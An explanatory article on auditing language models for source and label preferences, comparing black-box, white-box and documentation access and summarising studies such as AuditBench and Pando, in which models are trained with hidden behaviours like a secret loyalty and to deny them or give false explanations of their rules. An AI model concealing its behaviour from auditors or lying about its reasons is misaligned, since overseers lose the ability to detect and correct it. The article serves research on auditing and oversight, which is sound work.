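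White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations and the ability to retrain it, gives auditors more ways to look for failures. They can search for inputs that cause a failure by using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. They can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and details of how a company deploys its model, which they call outside-the-box access. For an assistant that searches the web, such access could be more useful than access to activations, because it could include the full list of search results the model received.

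They also argue that internal access can provide stronger evidence that a problem is absent. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. This argument works less well for source labels, because a model that reads a page will normally represent the name on it, whether or not the name affects its answer.

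A failed classifier can also mislead an auditor. In Gemma-4, a linear classifier could barely distinguish prompts with a wrong endorsement from prompts without one (AUC 0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing), yet the endorsement changed 476 of 757 correct answers. The classifier was linear and read only one place in the network, so the result doesn't refute the argument about all possible classifiers, but an auditor can only try some of them.

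Later studies compared auditors with and without internal access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best addition was a black-box tool in which another model wrote many passages of raw text for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Internal tools helped on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. But steering models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

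An ordinary customer is still in a worse position than the best auditor, because continuing raw text requires an interface that many companies don't offer to the public. Haiku 4.5 is also a small and now fairly old model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to make good use of evidence that a tool had uncovered, so a stronger investigator might gain more from the internal tools.

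In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internals add information or just make up for poor questioning. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, such as buying a car only if it meets certain conditions. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

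Asking the model for explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when those explanations were truthful. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track what drives the model's decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflect what is in the input.

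They also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the auditor already has. The outcome of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

The value of internal tools may also depend on the bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor investigated models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three internal tools helped it identify racial biases, but steering lowered its score on age biases by 0.21. Audits without internal access did better on models whose text mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). This suggests that reading explanations would be a poor way to find source preferences, since models rarely mention labels in their reasons.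 A label swap avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

All of these studies used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether the benefits of internal tools carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The investigator in *AuditBench* also had to discover what was wrong, whereas an auditor of source preferences usually already knows to vary the label. The auditor in *Pando* saw ten random cases and couldn't change one detail at a time, as an auditor does when swapping labels. These results therefore probably understate how well an auditor without internal access can answer a specific question about a known label. None of the studies tests whether an edit will work, which is the problem posed by model D.

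### What access auditors have

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When companies share more, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access and have days instead of weeks to work. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

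Even this access isn't assured. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Other kinds of access may be expanding. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September 2026, reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that such access may not produce useful results. GovAI wants these evaluators to start with model alignment and how companies control AI agents internally, so source preferences are unlikely to come first.

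Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint experts to do so. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can use this power when a company's information is insufficient or when a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including source code, and companies that refuse face fines. Draft procedural rules also covered model weights, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

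The power is meant for checking compliance with the Act and investigating systemic risks. A preference for one hotel site over another would probably not justify using it, though a strong political lean in a widely used news assistant might. For now, most evidence about source preferences in closed models comes from academics using the same interfaces as any paying developer.

### Measuring, locating and intervening

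Liao and Cao measure a preference, locate it inside the model and intervene on it, a chain they say "is not available to behavioral-only source-preference studies." Only locating the preference requires access to activations. Their measurement used only output probabilities, and researchers can intervene from outside by changing the prompt, the labels or which information is missing. In Liao and Cao's experiment, a one-sentence prompt reduced the override more than steering did.

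Their steering doesn't settle the question about model D either. Adding a direction to one of D's two routes would change D's output, even though removing that route would not. To look for a second route, they would have to remove the direction and check whether the outlet's name still affects the output.

Internal access revealed something new in the work on sources and users. Output tests had shown that models follow a wrong source more often than a wrong user, but a single mechanism that responds more strongly to sources would produce the same result. Removing the source direction and removing the user direction had separate effects, most clearly in two models, which is evidence against a single mechanism. A developer could look for similar evidence without examining a model's internals by training the model to resist users and then testing how much it defers to sources. That would be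 slower, and the training might change other things too.

The chain can break, as it does in Gemma-4, where no tested direction reliably controls the model's plain deference to sources. Nobody knows whether Gemma-4 has redundant routes, as model D does, or represents the decision in a form that a single direction can't capture.

The last step of the chain, checking whether an edit worked, also depends on outputs. A developer needs internal access to edit a direction, but has to run the label swap again to check the result. An outside auditor can run the same test without knowing which part of the network changed. If the developer had removed one of D's routes and announced a fix, the auditor would still measure a gap of 4 units.
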